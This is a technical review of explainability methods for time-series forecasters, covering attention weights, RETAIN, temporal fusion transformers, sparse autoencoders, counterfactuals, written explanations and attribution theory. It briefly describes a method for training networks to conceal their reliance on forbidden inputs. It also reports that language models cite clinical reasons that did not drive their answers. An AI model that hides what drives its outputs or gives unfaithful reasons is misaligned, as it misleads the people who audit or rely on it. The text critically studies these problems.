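Some forecasting models produce an explanation in the same run as the forecast. Hertel and colleagues timed a temporal fusion transformer, the type of network used for the Vienna blood-pressure forecasts. It produced importance scores in 0.01 to 0.03 seconds, while KernelSHAP took minutes for an ordinary transformer. The built-in scores are fast because the network already computes them as part of making its forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this alone does not make the scores accurate.

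### How attention computes its weights

Attention lets one position in a sequence draw on the others. The network turns each position into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the position it is working on with every key, converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

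The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose a forecaster uses three blood-pressure readings. The query and keys are single numbers, the query is 2, and each value is a change to the forecast in mmHg.

| Reading | Key | Score | e^score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
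|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes ago | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −10 | −0.90 |
| Five minutes ago | 0.5 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | +4 | +0.98 |
| Now | 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −1 | −0.67 |

The attention layer lowers the forecast by 0.59 mmHg. People read the attention weights as importance because there is one per time step and they look like percentages. In *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights*, Stefenon, Matos-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) still write that such weights let researchers assess a model without further post-hoc methods, although they combine the weights with SHAP, a post-hoc method, in their own work.

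In the example, the current reading has by far the highest weight but the smallest effect. The weights also cannot show that the middle reading raised the forecast while the others lowered it. In a real network, each value is a long list of numbers that later layers transform, so the last column of the table cannot be inspected.

Another problem arises when earlier layers have already mixed the readings. Suppose a recurrent layer keeps the oldest reading and replaces each later one with the average of that reading and the previous result. The position labelled "now" then contains half of the current reading and a quarter of each older one. If attention averages these mixtures with the same weights as before, the result is 38% oldest reading, 29% middle and 33% current, but a chart of the attention weights would still show 9% for the oldest.

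### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers first debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions in work on text. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), most of the debate concerned simple recurrent text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Those experiments are now dated and provide only indirect evidence about forecasters, but they show how to test attention weights.

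In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With recurrent networks, the average agreement between attention and gradients was below 0.5 on every task, and only 0.08 for one group of newsgroup posts. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. This is consistent with the explanation that the recurrent layer lowers agreement by mixing information across words.

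Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the network had put a high weight on the word "waste". Alternative weights emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

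In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. The search set new weights for each text separately, detached from the layers that normally compute them, so no trained network had produced those weights. It also had a great deal of freedom, because an average film review in the data had 179 words, each with its own weight, and the search had to match only one number. They also argued that a second explanation can exist without making the first one false.

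They proposed four tests of their own:

- They forced the network to weight all words equally. On two sets of news articles this hardly affected accuracy, so attention there had little to explain.
- They trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. For summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied a lot.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word alone. On the diabetes task its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.753 with the original weights and 0.404 with equal ones.
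- They trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions with different weights. It matched the original F1 score of 0.775 on the diabetes task. But when they gave weights from such a copy to the simpler network, it scored only 0.503.

The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, but a network with quite different weights could make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

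Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and observed how quickly the model's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that multiplying each weight by its gradient gave a better ranking than the weight alone. The gradient adds some information about how the output responds, which the weight lacks. *The elephant in the interpretability room* also describes a 2020 method for training networks to put little weight on chosen words while still relying on them. A lender could use the same method to hide a forecaster's dependence on a forbidden input.

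In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) trained networks on doctors' and nurses' notes to predict outcomes such as readmission within 30 days or death within a year. Attention improved the predictions, raising the AUC for readmission from 0.63 to 0.71. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't.) But the attention weights of the recurrent networks agreed only weakly with gradients. Average agreement was between 0.24 and 0.49. When the researchers replaced the learned weights with weights from a simple logistic regression on word counts, the AUC for death within a year fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, although the new weights could differ considerably from the old ones.

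Hertel and colleagues trained a temporal fusion transformer five times on the same electricity data. The importance it gave to each input varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 5 percentage points. For SHAP scores of an ordinary transformer, the standard deviation was below 1 point. The temporal fusion transformer's importances come from variable-selection weights rather than attention over time, but both kinds of weight are learned in training and can differ between runs.

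### RETAIN: attention over a patient's visits

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, had tried to prevent the mixing problem before the dispute began. Their network predicts a diagnosis from a patient's past visits, each recorded as a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. It converts each visit x(j) into a list of numbers v(j) by a linear formula that uses no other visit. Two recurrent networks then go through the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a weight α(j) for the whole visit, and the other a list of weights β(j) for the entries of v(j). The network adds up the weighted visits,

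c = Σ α(j) β(j) ⊙ v(j),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and a final layer with weights W turns c into a risk.

Only the weights depend on several visits at once. With the weights held fixed, the score behind the risk splits exactly into one contribution per code:

contribution of code k at visit j = α(j) × W(β(j) ⊙ e(k)) × x(j, k),

where e(k) is the list of numbers that the linear formula assigns to code k. A contribution can be positive or negative, so unlike a plain attention weight it shows the direction of the effect.

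Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, using 18 months of codes. It reached an AUC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression on code counts. Choi and colleagues illustrated the explanations on a single patient, for whom old skin complaints contributed little and recent heart problems contributed a lot. This is plausible, but they did not check the contributions against another measure across many patients.

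Holding the weights fixed is a weakness because removing one entry from a record can change the weights of the others. Suppose a record contains only two relevant entries, valve disease and a heart drug. Valve disease contributes +1.5 and the drug −0.2, for a total of 1.3. Without the drug, the recurrent networks would give valve disease a higher weight, raising its contribution to +2.1. Deleting the drug would therefore raise the score by 0.8, four times as much as its contribution suggests.

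When Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to the real patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, and the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit shrank. Part of the drugs' effect therefore appeared, again, in the scores of other codes.

### The temporal fusion transformer

In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) designed a network that handles three kinds of input: fixed facts such as a patient's identity, measurements available only for the past, and things already known about the future, such as the day of the week. The network produces one set of weights for variables and another for time steps.

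The variable-selection weights come first. At each time step, a small network takes all the inputs and returns one positive weight v(t, j) per input, with a sum of 1. Each input also passes through a small network g of its own, and the weights set the mixture:

mixture(t) = Σ v(t, j) × g(j, x(t, j)).

A weight alone does not show how much an input adds to the mixture, because a weight of 0.2 on a transformed value of 10 adds the same amount as a weight of 0.8 on 2.5. The network also computes the weights separately for fixed, past and future inputs. In Lim and colleagues' electricity data, the customer's identity received a weight of 1.000 because it was the only fixed input.

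A recurrent layer then processes the mixtures in order, so each position contains information from its neighbours before attention begins. Ordinary transformers run several attention calculations side by side, each with its own values, which makes their weights hard to compare. The temporal fusion transformer uses the same values in all of them and averages the weights, so a user sees one weight per time step and horizon. This simplifies the chart, but each position still contains information from its neighbours. Gated connections also let information reach the forecast without passing through the attention layer, and the attention chart omits that information.

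For each horizon, the network predicts the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Training uses a lopsided penalty. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 9 if the outcome is 10 units above the prediction and 1 if it is 10 units below, which pushes the prediction up until about 90% of outcomes fall below it. If the network has learned well, 80% of outcomes fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles. This range shows how uncertain the forecast is but doesn't explain what led to it.

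In their financial example, Lim and colleagues forecast the volatility of share indices over the next five trading days from the past year of data. Among past inputs, volatility had a median weight of 0.647. Among inputs known for the future, the day of the month had the highest median weight, 0.635, which the researchers tentatively linked to trading patterns at the turn of the month. But the weight for day of the month was below 0.07 in a tenth of cases and above 0.91 in another tenth, so the median describes few individual forecasts. On average, attention was spread evenly over the year, but it shifted during the 2008 financial crisis.

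They suggest that experts could use such patterns as a sanity check and so come to trust the model. This check would test whether the patterns are plausible. They also retrained the network with parts removed. Replacing the variable-selection weights with fixed ones raised the 90th-percentile loss by 4.1% on average. The component evidently improves accuracy, but the experiment does not show whether inputs with higher weights matter more to a forecast.

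### A clinical case: forecasting glucose

In *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction*, Rodriguez-Almeida, Betancort and colleagues (2025) used this network to forecast glucose one hour ahead for people with type 1 diabetes. They cite a study by Zeng and colleagues in which shuffling the inputs did not worsen the forecasts of several transformer models, which suggests these models had learned little about the order of events. A chart of attention over time would mean little for such a model. Zeng and colleagues did not test the temporal fusion transformer, whose recurrent layer processes the steps in order.

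One data set, WARIFA, covered 29 people for a year, with a sensor reading every 15 minutes and a 24-hour look-back window. The other, OhioT1DM, covered 12 people for eight weeks, with readings every five minutes and an eight-hour window. It also recorded insulin and carbohydrates. The researchers trained a series of networks, adding one input each time.

On WARIFA, the best network used glucose, the person's identity, the hour, the day of the week, the day of the month and the month. It had 32% lower error than a network using only glucose. More than 99% of its forecasts fell in the zones of a standard error chart that count as clinically safe, but only 85% were within 15 mg/dL of the true value (or within 15%, for values of 100 mg/dL and above), below the 95% that the standard for glucose meters requires. On OhioT1DM, the best network had an average error of 27.0 mg/dL over the hour, against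 31.3 and 32.3 in two earlier studies, but fell short of the glucose-meter standard on both measures. In one example, it forecast high glucose with a narrow range and was badly wrong. Someone who trusted that range might have taken insulin and ended up with dangerously low glucose.

Most of the WARIFA networks put high attention on the oldest and newest readings. The best one spread its attention more evenly, and the researchers suggest that more even attention goes with better forecasts. Their other data set hardly supports this, since the best OhioT1DM network had an especially sharp peak, with about ten times as much attention on the oldest reading as on most of the middle ones. The OhioT1DM windows went back only eight hours, so a daily rhythm doesn't readily explain this peak, as it could in a 24-hour window. The peak may come from the reading's position in the window rather than from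 anything about glucose.

The variable weights are also hard to interpret. In the best OhioT1DM network, the insulin dose taken with meals or for corrections ranked second, which is plausible, but its weight cannot show that insulin lowers glucose. In the best WARIFA network, the day of the month ranked above the glucose readings among past inputs, although adding the day without the month had not improved the forecasts.

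The way the researchers split the data may explain this. They cut the year into overlapping windows, each starting one reading after the last, and randomly divided each quarter into training and test sets. If they assigned windows individually, a test window and a training window could share 95 of their 96 input readings and three of the four values to be forecast. Identity, month, day and hour together would pick out the matching training windows almost exactly. The network could then have given the calendar inputs high weights because they helped it recall the answer, an advantage that would disappear with a new year of data.

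The study did not test whether the weights were faithful. The researchers estimate that measuring each variable's importance by retraining the network with different inputs would have required 94 more experiments and about 470 days. Retraining shows how useful a variable is for forecasting, but altering a variable and rerunning the finished network is a much faster way to test whether the network relies on it. The researchers warn that the attention charts show averages over everyone and need clinical validation before patients or doctors use them as a guide.

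### Forecasts made of readable parts

Another approach is to make the output readable. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) builds a forecaster from a chain of blocks. Each block produces a partial forecast and an approximation of its input. The next block receives that input minus the approximation, and the final forecast is the sum of the partial forecasts.

In the interpretable version, the early blocks can only draw a trend and the later ones only a repeating cycle. With t running from 0 to just under 1 over the forecast period, the two parts are

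trend = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² (and perhaps a t³ term),

cycle = φ₀ + sums of terms φ cos(2πit) and φ′ sin(2πit) for i = 1, 2, ….

A bank might forecast 170 loan applications for one day as the sum of a trend of 200 and a weekly cycle of −30. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) adds a component for outside inputs to this kind of decomposition and applies it to electricity prices. Concept-based models similarly compute the forecast from quantities that a person can name.

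The parts add up to the forecast, so in that sense the explanation is faithful by design. But a deep network computes θ and φ from the look-back window, and the split does not show which past measurements made the trend rise. The split is also not unique, because both formulas contain a constant. A network could move 50 applications from the trend to the cycle and output a trend of 150 and a cycle of +20 for the same forecast of 170. The slowest cycle in the formula lasts as long as the forecast period, so in a six-month forecast the rising half of a yearly cycle would tend to look like a trend.

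An additive forecaster explains more of the calculation. Each input has a curve of its own, and the forecast is a constant plus the heights of the curves:

ŷ = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … .

A small neural network can learn each curve. Anyone can then plot the curve for heart rate and read off how much a rate of 105 raises or lowers the forecast. The model makes no other calculation, so the curves describe it completely and faithfully.

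Additive models cannot represent an effect that depends on a combination of inputs, such as the earlier example's extra drop of 6 mmHg when low pressure and a fast heart rate occur together. Suppose four groups of patients are equally common: those with both signs, only low pressure, only a fast heart rate, and neither. The best additive model subtracts 4.5 mmHg for patients with both signs and 1.5 for patients with one, and adds 1.5 for patients with neither. Its curves show exactly how it makes its forecasts, but those forecasts are off by 1.5 mmHg in every group. A designer can add a joint surface for a pair of inputs, but each surface makes the model harder to read. Autocorrelation also means that neighbouring readings are often nearly equal. Raising the curve for one reading and lowering the curve for the other then barely changes the forecasts, so two equally accurate models can have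 quite different curves.

### What readable designs cost in accuracy

The next table compares readable networks with less readable ones from the same studies. Higher AUC and lower errors are better.

| Readable network | Task and measure | Readable | Less readable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | Heart failure, AUC | 0.8705 | 0.8706 | Choi and colleagues |
| N-BEATS, trend and cycle | 100,000 competition series, % error | 11.174 | 11.168 | Oreshkin and colleagues |
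| N-BEATS, trend and cycle | Tourism series, % error | 18.97 | 18.47 | Oreshkin and colleagues |
| Temporal fusion transformer | Electricity load, error in MW | 390.8 | 263.1 | Hertel and colleagues |
| Temporal fusion transformer | Electricity price, error in €/MWh | 34.52 | 35.79 | Hertel and colleagues |
| SHAPformer | Electricity load, error in MW | 265.9 | 263.1 | Hertel and colleagues |
| SHAPformer | Electricity price, error in €/MWh | 33.00 | 35.79 | Hertel and colleagues |

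Most of the differences are small, and some favour the readable network. But each N-BEATS result is the median forecast of 180 networks, and the median of 180 totals need not equal the median trend plus the median cycle. A user who wants parts that add up exactly may have to use a single network, or averages instead of medians.

In a 2026 study of electricity load, the temporal fusion transformer's error was 49% higher than the ordinary transformer's. Hertel and colleagues attribute this to greater variation between training runs and to large errors just before Christmas. The model's attention cannot draw on later positions, so it could not use the coming holidays when forecasting the days before them. In the glucose study a year earlier, the same design had beaten a convolutional network by 13%. These results show little sign of a fixed accuracy penalty for readable networks, and the task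 seems to matter more.

SHAPformer's scores are more likely to be faithful than attention weights are, because it computes them by hiding inputs and measuring how the forecast changes. Its main drawback is training time, which was about 3.5 hours on the load data, compared with 16 minutes for the ordinary transformer.

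## Internal features, altered inputs and written explanations

A high importance score for a blood-pressure reading does not show which pattern the network responded to. A reading of 65 mmHg might matter because it is low, because it ends a steep fall or because it breaks a daily rhythm. Some researchers therefore look for such patterns inside the network. Others look for changes to the past readings that would have changed the forecast, or have a language model explain the forecast in words.

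### Patterns inside the network

Between its input and its forecast, a network represents the series as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Each number usually takes part in many patterns at once, so reading the numbers one by one is of little use. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a hidden state h as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary:

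z = TopK(A(h − b) + c), ĥ = Bz + b.

TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, and each column of B is one feature. If only features 12 and 40 are active, with strengths 2 and 0.5, the rebuilt state is b + 2 × (feature 12) + 0.5 × (feature 40). Training adjusts A, B, b and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² over many hidden states, while the forecaster stays fixed. This objective does not tie features to trends, cycles or drugs, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

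In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) applied the method to Chronos-T5-Large, a time series foundation model with 710 million parameters. Each of the model's hidden states has 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoders represented it with 8,192 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. Mishra set one feature at a time to zero, ran the rest of the network on the rebuilt state and measured the change in forecast error on ETT, a data set from electricity transformers.

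All 392 removals made the forecasts worse. The largest effects came from the middle of the encoder, the part of the network that processes past values. There the median increase in error was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61, and removing 64 features together raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. Mishra also labelled features by checking which properties of artificial series they correlated with. In the middle layer, 1,024 features correlated with upward shifts in level and only 45 with seasonal cycles. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than cycles. But about three-quarters of that layer's features got no label, and the label counts do not show whether the features with the largest effects were the ones that detect shifts.

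In the encoder's final layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with hardly any variation between features, yet removing all 200 together left it almost unchanged (3.59 before, 3.58 after). If each feature really lowered the error by 2.37, removing all of them should have raised it. A likely explanation is that the autoencoder copies the hidden state imperfectly, and using the copy adds about 2.37 to the error whichever feature is removed. Mishra reports no run that uses the copy with nothing removed, which would test this explanation. The evidence that every feature matters is therefore weak. The large differences between features in the middle layer are better evidence, because a constant copying error cannot produce them.

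Liu and Xie (2026) made that comparison in *TSAE*. Also using ETT data, they studied PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short overlapping stretches. Their autoencoder has one dictionary shared by all variables and a small private one for each variable. It computes separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, and a penalty discourages features from switching on and off between similar neighbouring stretches. A final round of training pushes the forecast from the rebuilt state towards the forecast from the original.

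On three ETT data sets, forecasts made from TSAE's rebuilt states were 4.3% to 26.4% closer to the original forecasts than those from the best of four other autoencoders. Part of this gain may come from TSAE's final round of training, which the others did not get. On DLinear, a much simpler forecaster, one of the older designs did better than TSAE.

Liu and Xie then removed features that tracked a visible property of the series, such as its slope. As a control, they removed similarly active features that tracked it less well. For features shared between variables, removing those that tracked the property changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the controls. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on one data set but only 1.30 and 1.06 on the other two, so a feature with a clear meaning may still have little effect on the forecast.

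*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) encodes the input series instead of the hidden states. The method only needs to run the forecaster, so it also works on models that a company offers online. It breaks the series into features and rebuilds the series from them. Training also rewards a rebuilt series that leads to the same forecast as the original. The method then removes the important features and measures the squared change in the forecast. For PatchTST on one ETT data set, the change was 2.12, compared with 1.90 for the next-best method and 1.00 for integrated gradients. TimeSAE trained on that data set still scored 2.09 on another.

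Those numbers warrant some caution. The score compares the forecast from the rebuilt series with the forecast from the original, so a poor reconstruction also raises it. The paper also reports identical results, including the margins of error, for an ETT data set and an unrelated artificial one. Because the dictionary describes the series, a TimeSAE feature shows that the forecast responds to a pattern in the input, but not that the network represents that pattern internally.

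### What a feature's name establishes

Suppose an autoencoder trained on a blood-pressure forecaster has a feature that becomes active after doses of propofol, and a researcher names it "propofol response". The feature may instead respond to any fast fall in pressure. To check the name, the researcher would have to look at falls without propofol and at doses without a fall. Even if the name is correct, the researcher would still have to remove the feature to test whether the forecast depends on it. A change in the forecast would show only how the model works and would not be evidence that propofol lowered this patient's pressure. Liu and Xie draw the same distinctions and call their removal test a measure of sensitivity rather than of cause.

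Clinicians can judge whether the name given to a feature is plausible, but finding out whether the feature affects a model's predictions requires a separate test. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, a language model named the features of networks that predict death, readmission and long stays from 48 hours of intensive-care data. Four clinicians rated 30 of the names, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. In separate tests, removing the features ranked as most important affected the predictions more than removing features in random order.

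In a concept bottleneck, designers name the features in advance. They choose concepts such as "trend over the last ten minutes" or "recent drug effect", train one layer of the network to represent them, and have the network compute its forecast from that layer. A user can then change a concept's value and see how the forecast changes. Mishra cites a 2024 framework by van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema that applies the idea to time series transformers. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose the concepts and an existing network usually needs retraining. The names can also be misleading, because a unit trained to track recent drug doses may carry other information that helps the forecast.

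### The smallest change that would alter the forecast

A counterfactual explanation answers a question that a doctor might well ask: how different would the past have had to be for the forecast to be acceptable? Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, state the problem as a search for an altered window x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ + (share of time steps changed by more than τ),

subject to L(w) ≤ ŷ′(w) ≤ U(w) at every horizon w.

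Here ŷ′ is the forecast from x′, L and U are the limits of the desired range, and τ is a change small enough to ignore. The first term keeps the changes small, and the second limits how many there are.

The linear forecaster from the earlier examples computes 10 + 0.6 × pressure now + 0.3 × pressure five minutes ago − 0.1 × heart rate, which gives 61.0 mmHg for a patient with readings of 65, 75 and 105. If only distance counts, the smallest change that brings the forecast to at least 65 raises the current pressure to 70.2 and the earlier one to 77.6, and lowers the heart rate to 104.1. With a heavy enough penalty on the number of changed readings, the solution raises only the current pressure, to 71.7.

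For a deep network, a computer has to search for an altered input that gives the desired forecast. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023) start from the real window and use gradients to adjust it gradually until the forecast enters the chosen range or 100 steps have passed. Their objective has no term for the size of the change, so the result tends to stay close to the original only because the search starts there and stops early.

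The method was tested on blood-pressure records from 1,035 cardiovascular patients, using 24 hours of mean arterial pressure to forecast the next eight. Across four networks, 89% to 94% of the new forecast values fell in the desired range, compared with 38% to 67% for two simple alternatives, and 62% to 85% of the input readings stayed roughly the same. On S&P 500 share prices, the method brought 56% to 93% of the forecast values into the range.

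In a separate runtime test, the search took between 1 and 20 seconds per series, depending on the network. Voets and colleagues replace the search with a single trained network that produces the changes for any window in about 0.007 seconds. They tested this approach on cash withdrawals, electricity, tourism and a mixed set of daily series, but not on medical data.

Such changes show which other inputs would have produced a different output. The optimisation problem used to find them contains the forecaster and the record but no model of how a patient responds to treatment, so both papers go too far in presenting the changes as potentially actionable. Voets and colleagues, for example, mention clinicians who want to know how a patient's state must change to prevent a deterioration.

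This confusion could be dangerous with insulin. People take large doses with large meals, so a model trained on ordinary records may learn that large doses go with high glucose. If it predicts 210 mg/dL and the desired range is 70 to 180, the smallest change that brings the forecast down could be a smaller insulin dose. That result would correctly describe the model and could help a developer find faults, but following it as advice could put someone in hospital. In the blood-pressure example, the change includes a slower heart rate. But a fast heart rate may be keeping up a bleeding patient's blood pressure, and a drug that slows the heart could make that pressure fall.

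Users also can't change past values, such as a patient's blood pressure five minutes ago or last week's closing prices. Isaac, Collin and Patel (2025) designed a glucose forecaster that can instead simulate how planned changes would affect the forecast. The simulation is reliable only if the network has learned the effects of those changes correctly, and accurate forecasts from ordinary records don't guarantee that it has.

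A counterfactual is of little use, even for understanding the model, unless a patient could have produced the altered record. A search may find that the forecast becomes acceptable if a single reading jumps from 58 to 90 mmHg for fifteen seconds, or if mean pressure rises above systolic pressure, which is its upper limit. The network's response to such an off-distribution input is weak evidence of how it treats real records. A designer can limit how fast each variable may change, keep age and past doses fixed, and require related measurements to be consistent. Wang and colleagues measured how far the altered windows were from the originals but did not check whether a patient's circulation could produce them. Voets and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly keep the altered series within the distribution of the data.

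### Explanations in words

Many people would rather read a sentence than a chart of scores. A language model can write one for any forecast, but it is harder to judge whether the sentence is any good. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an explanation is useful if it helps someone reproduce the forecast. GPT-4 receives the past series, the forecast, a statistical summary and a list of the most important time points, and writes two or three sentences without specific numbers. A second copy of GPT-4, standing in for a human reader, sees the past series and a tip based on the explanation, and tries to reproduce the forecast. The closer its prediction is to the original forecast, the better the explanation.

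An explanation might fit only the series it was written for. In another version of the test, GPT-4 therefore writes a program that generates a new series to match the explanation. The forecaster forecasts the new series, and the stand-in reader tries to reproduce that forecast using the original explanation.

Aksu and colleagues ran both versions on yearly series from three collections, with five forecasters that included deep networks and simple statistical models. The correct explanation beat no explanation in all 30 comparisons. But an explanation of a random forecast also beat no explanation in 28 of them, probably because the text included a helpful description of the past series. The correct explanation always did better than the explanation of a random forecast, though sometimes only slightly.

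The human study used 20 examples on which both versions of the test agreed. People drew a forecast for each series, then redrew it after reading the explanation. Explanations that the test had classed as useful brought people's forecasts 5% closer to the model's, and the others moved them 11% further away. When people saw the model's forecast and judged the explanations, they agreed moderately with the test (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

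The study shows that some written explanations help people anticipate a forecaster's predictions and that others make this harder. It does not show that the helpful ones are faithful, because the writer had seen the forecast. In one example, the stand-in reader expected a recent decline to continue, while the forecaster predicted a flat line. The explanation mentioned a "rather flat trajectory", which described the forecast but gave no reason for it, and the reader's error fell from 1.04 to 0.04. The measure also gives a perfect score to anyone who reproduces the model's forecast, even if that forecast is bad.

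Written explanations are a greater risk in medicine, where a language model can easily produce plausible reasons. If it is told that a patient's blood pressure is likely to fall and that the record contains a dose of propofol, it will probably mention the propofol, even if the forecaster doesn't use drug data. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, most of the symptoms that language models cited for their own clinical answers had not driven those answers. Here the language model has to explain another network's calculation without access to it.

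*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (November 2026) compared two ways of generating written explanations of a network's predictions. For each of 50 patients, a language model wrote one explanation from the patient's data and the named internal features that had most influenced the prediction, and another from the same data and the measurements with the highest integrated-gradients scores. A second language model preferred the feature-based explanation for its clinical reasoning in 33 cases and the other in 15. For faithfulness, it preferred the feature-based explanation in 15 cases and the other in 11, with 24 ties. Four clinicians also leaned towards the feature-based explanations on reasoning and were nearly evenly split on faithfulness.

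When the researchers removed the features' names, the judges no longer clearly favored the feature-based explanations. Much of the explanations' appeal had come from the medical vocabulary in those names. The judges also rated faithfulness by reading the explanations, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it that way. The paper itself warns that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source. A stricter test would change the part of the record that each reason refers to and rerun the network to see whether the prediction changes.

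## What mathematical analysis shows about attribution scores

Two blood-pressure readings taken fifteen seconds apart are usually almost equal. When both are low and a network forecasts low pressure, it is hard to tell which reading the forecast depended on, because a network that uses only one can make nearly the same forecasts as a network that uses both. Attribution methods still give each reading a separate score. Mathematical analysis can show what determines those scores and what we cannot infer from them.

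### Two forecasters with identical forecasts

A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, builds its argument on a very simple case. Let x1 be the older reading and x2 the newer one, and suppose that they are always equal. Compare the forecasters

f1 = x2 and f3 = x2 + 0.5 × (x2 − x1).

The bracket is zero for every real patient, so the forecasts are identical. For example, when both readings are 70 mmHg, both forecasters return 70. But the gradient with respect to the older reading, x1, is 0 in f1 and −0.5 in f3, so a saliency map would highlight that reading only for f3.

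The 0.5 is arbitrary, because the formula x2 + k × (x2 − x1) gives the same forecasts on real data for any number k. With k = −1 it reduces to x1, and the forecaster does not use the newer reading. Since every k is equally accurate, the data cannot determine k, and its value will depend on details of training such as the random starting point.

Real readings differ slightly, so the training data provide a little information for telling the functions apart. If pressure falls from 72 to 70, f1 forecasts 70 and f3 forecasts 69. The Vienna network's average error was 4 mmHg, so a 1 mmHg difference would be hard to detect without a lot of data.

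### Two conditions for a correct score

The preprint proposes two conditions that attribution scores should meet:

- The scores depend only on what the forecaster does with realistic inputs. Since f1 and f3 agree on all of these, they must get the same scores.
- An input scores zero if it adds nothing to the forecast once all the other inputs are known.

The aim is to recover the forecaster's dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each past value to each forecast value that depends on it directly. The preprint calls an explanation DAG-faithful if it implies the same dependencies and independencies as this graph. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of arrows that never form a loop.)

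The researchers tested several methods on f1, f3 and a third forecaster, f2, which adds a multiple of x1 to f1 and so does depend on the older reading. The table gives the older reading's score, averaged over many inputs.

| Method | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score, according to the preprint | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
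| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods are wrong only on f3. ShapTime, another adaptation of Shapley values to forecasting, gives the older reading a high score even when the formula doesn't use it. FIT and WinIT return zero every time, so they are right about f1 and f3 but miss a reading that f2 uses. Dynamask gets all three right, but only because a score of 0.01 counts as a detection, while the same score counts as an error for TS-MULE on f1.

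Some of these results are proved, including the gradient result, which takes one line of algebra. The preprint also proves a result about scores that consider one input at a time by comparing the average forecast for patients with a given x1 with the average for all patients. If pressure readings are equal on average, patients whose older reading is 10 mmHg low have f1 forecasts that are also 10 low, so the older reading gets a score of 10 even though f1 doesn't use it. For the formula x2 − 2 × x1, those patients' forecasts are 10 mmHg high. The preprint's score uses only the size of the difference, so it is again 10, and a forecaster that ignores x1 gets the same score as one that relies on it heavily. Keeping the sign would separate these two cases, but f1's older reading would still get a nonzero score.

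The preprint then extends this result to SHAP, LIME and TimeSHAP, and states as a theorem that both main versions of SHAP give the older reading credit in f1. The proof does not establish this, and the preprint's table contradicts it, since KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP both give the reading a score of exactly zero. The table does show that these methods do not always meet the two conditions. But the counterexamples are linear formulas with two inputs, and the preprint does not show how often a deep forecaster behaves like f3.

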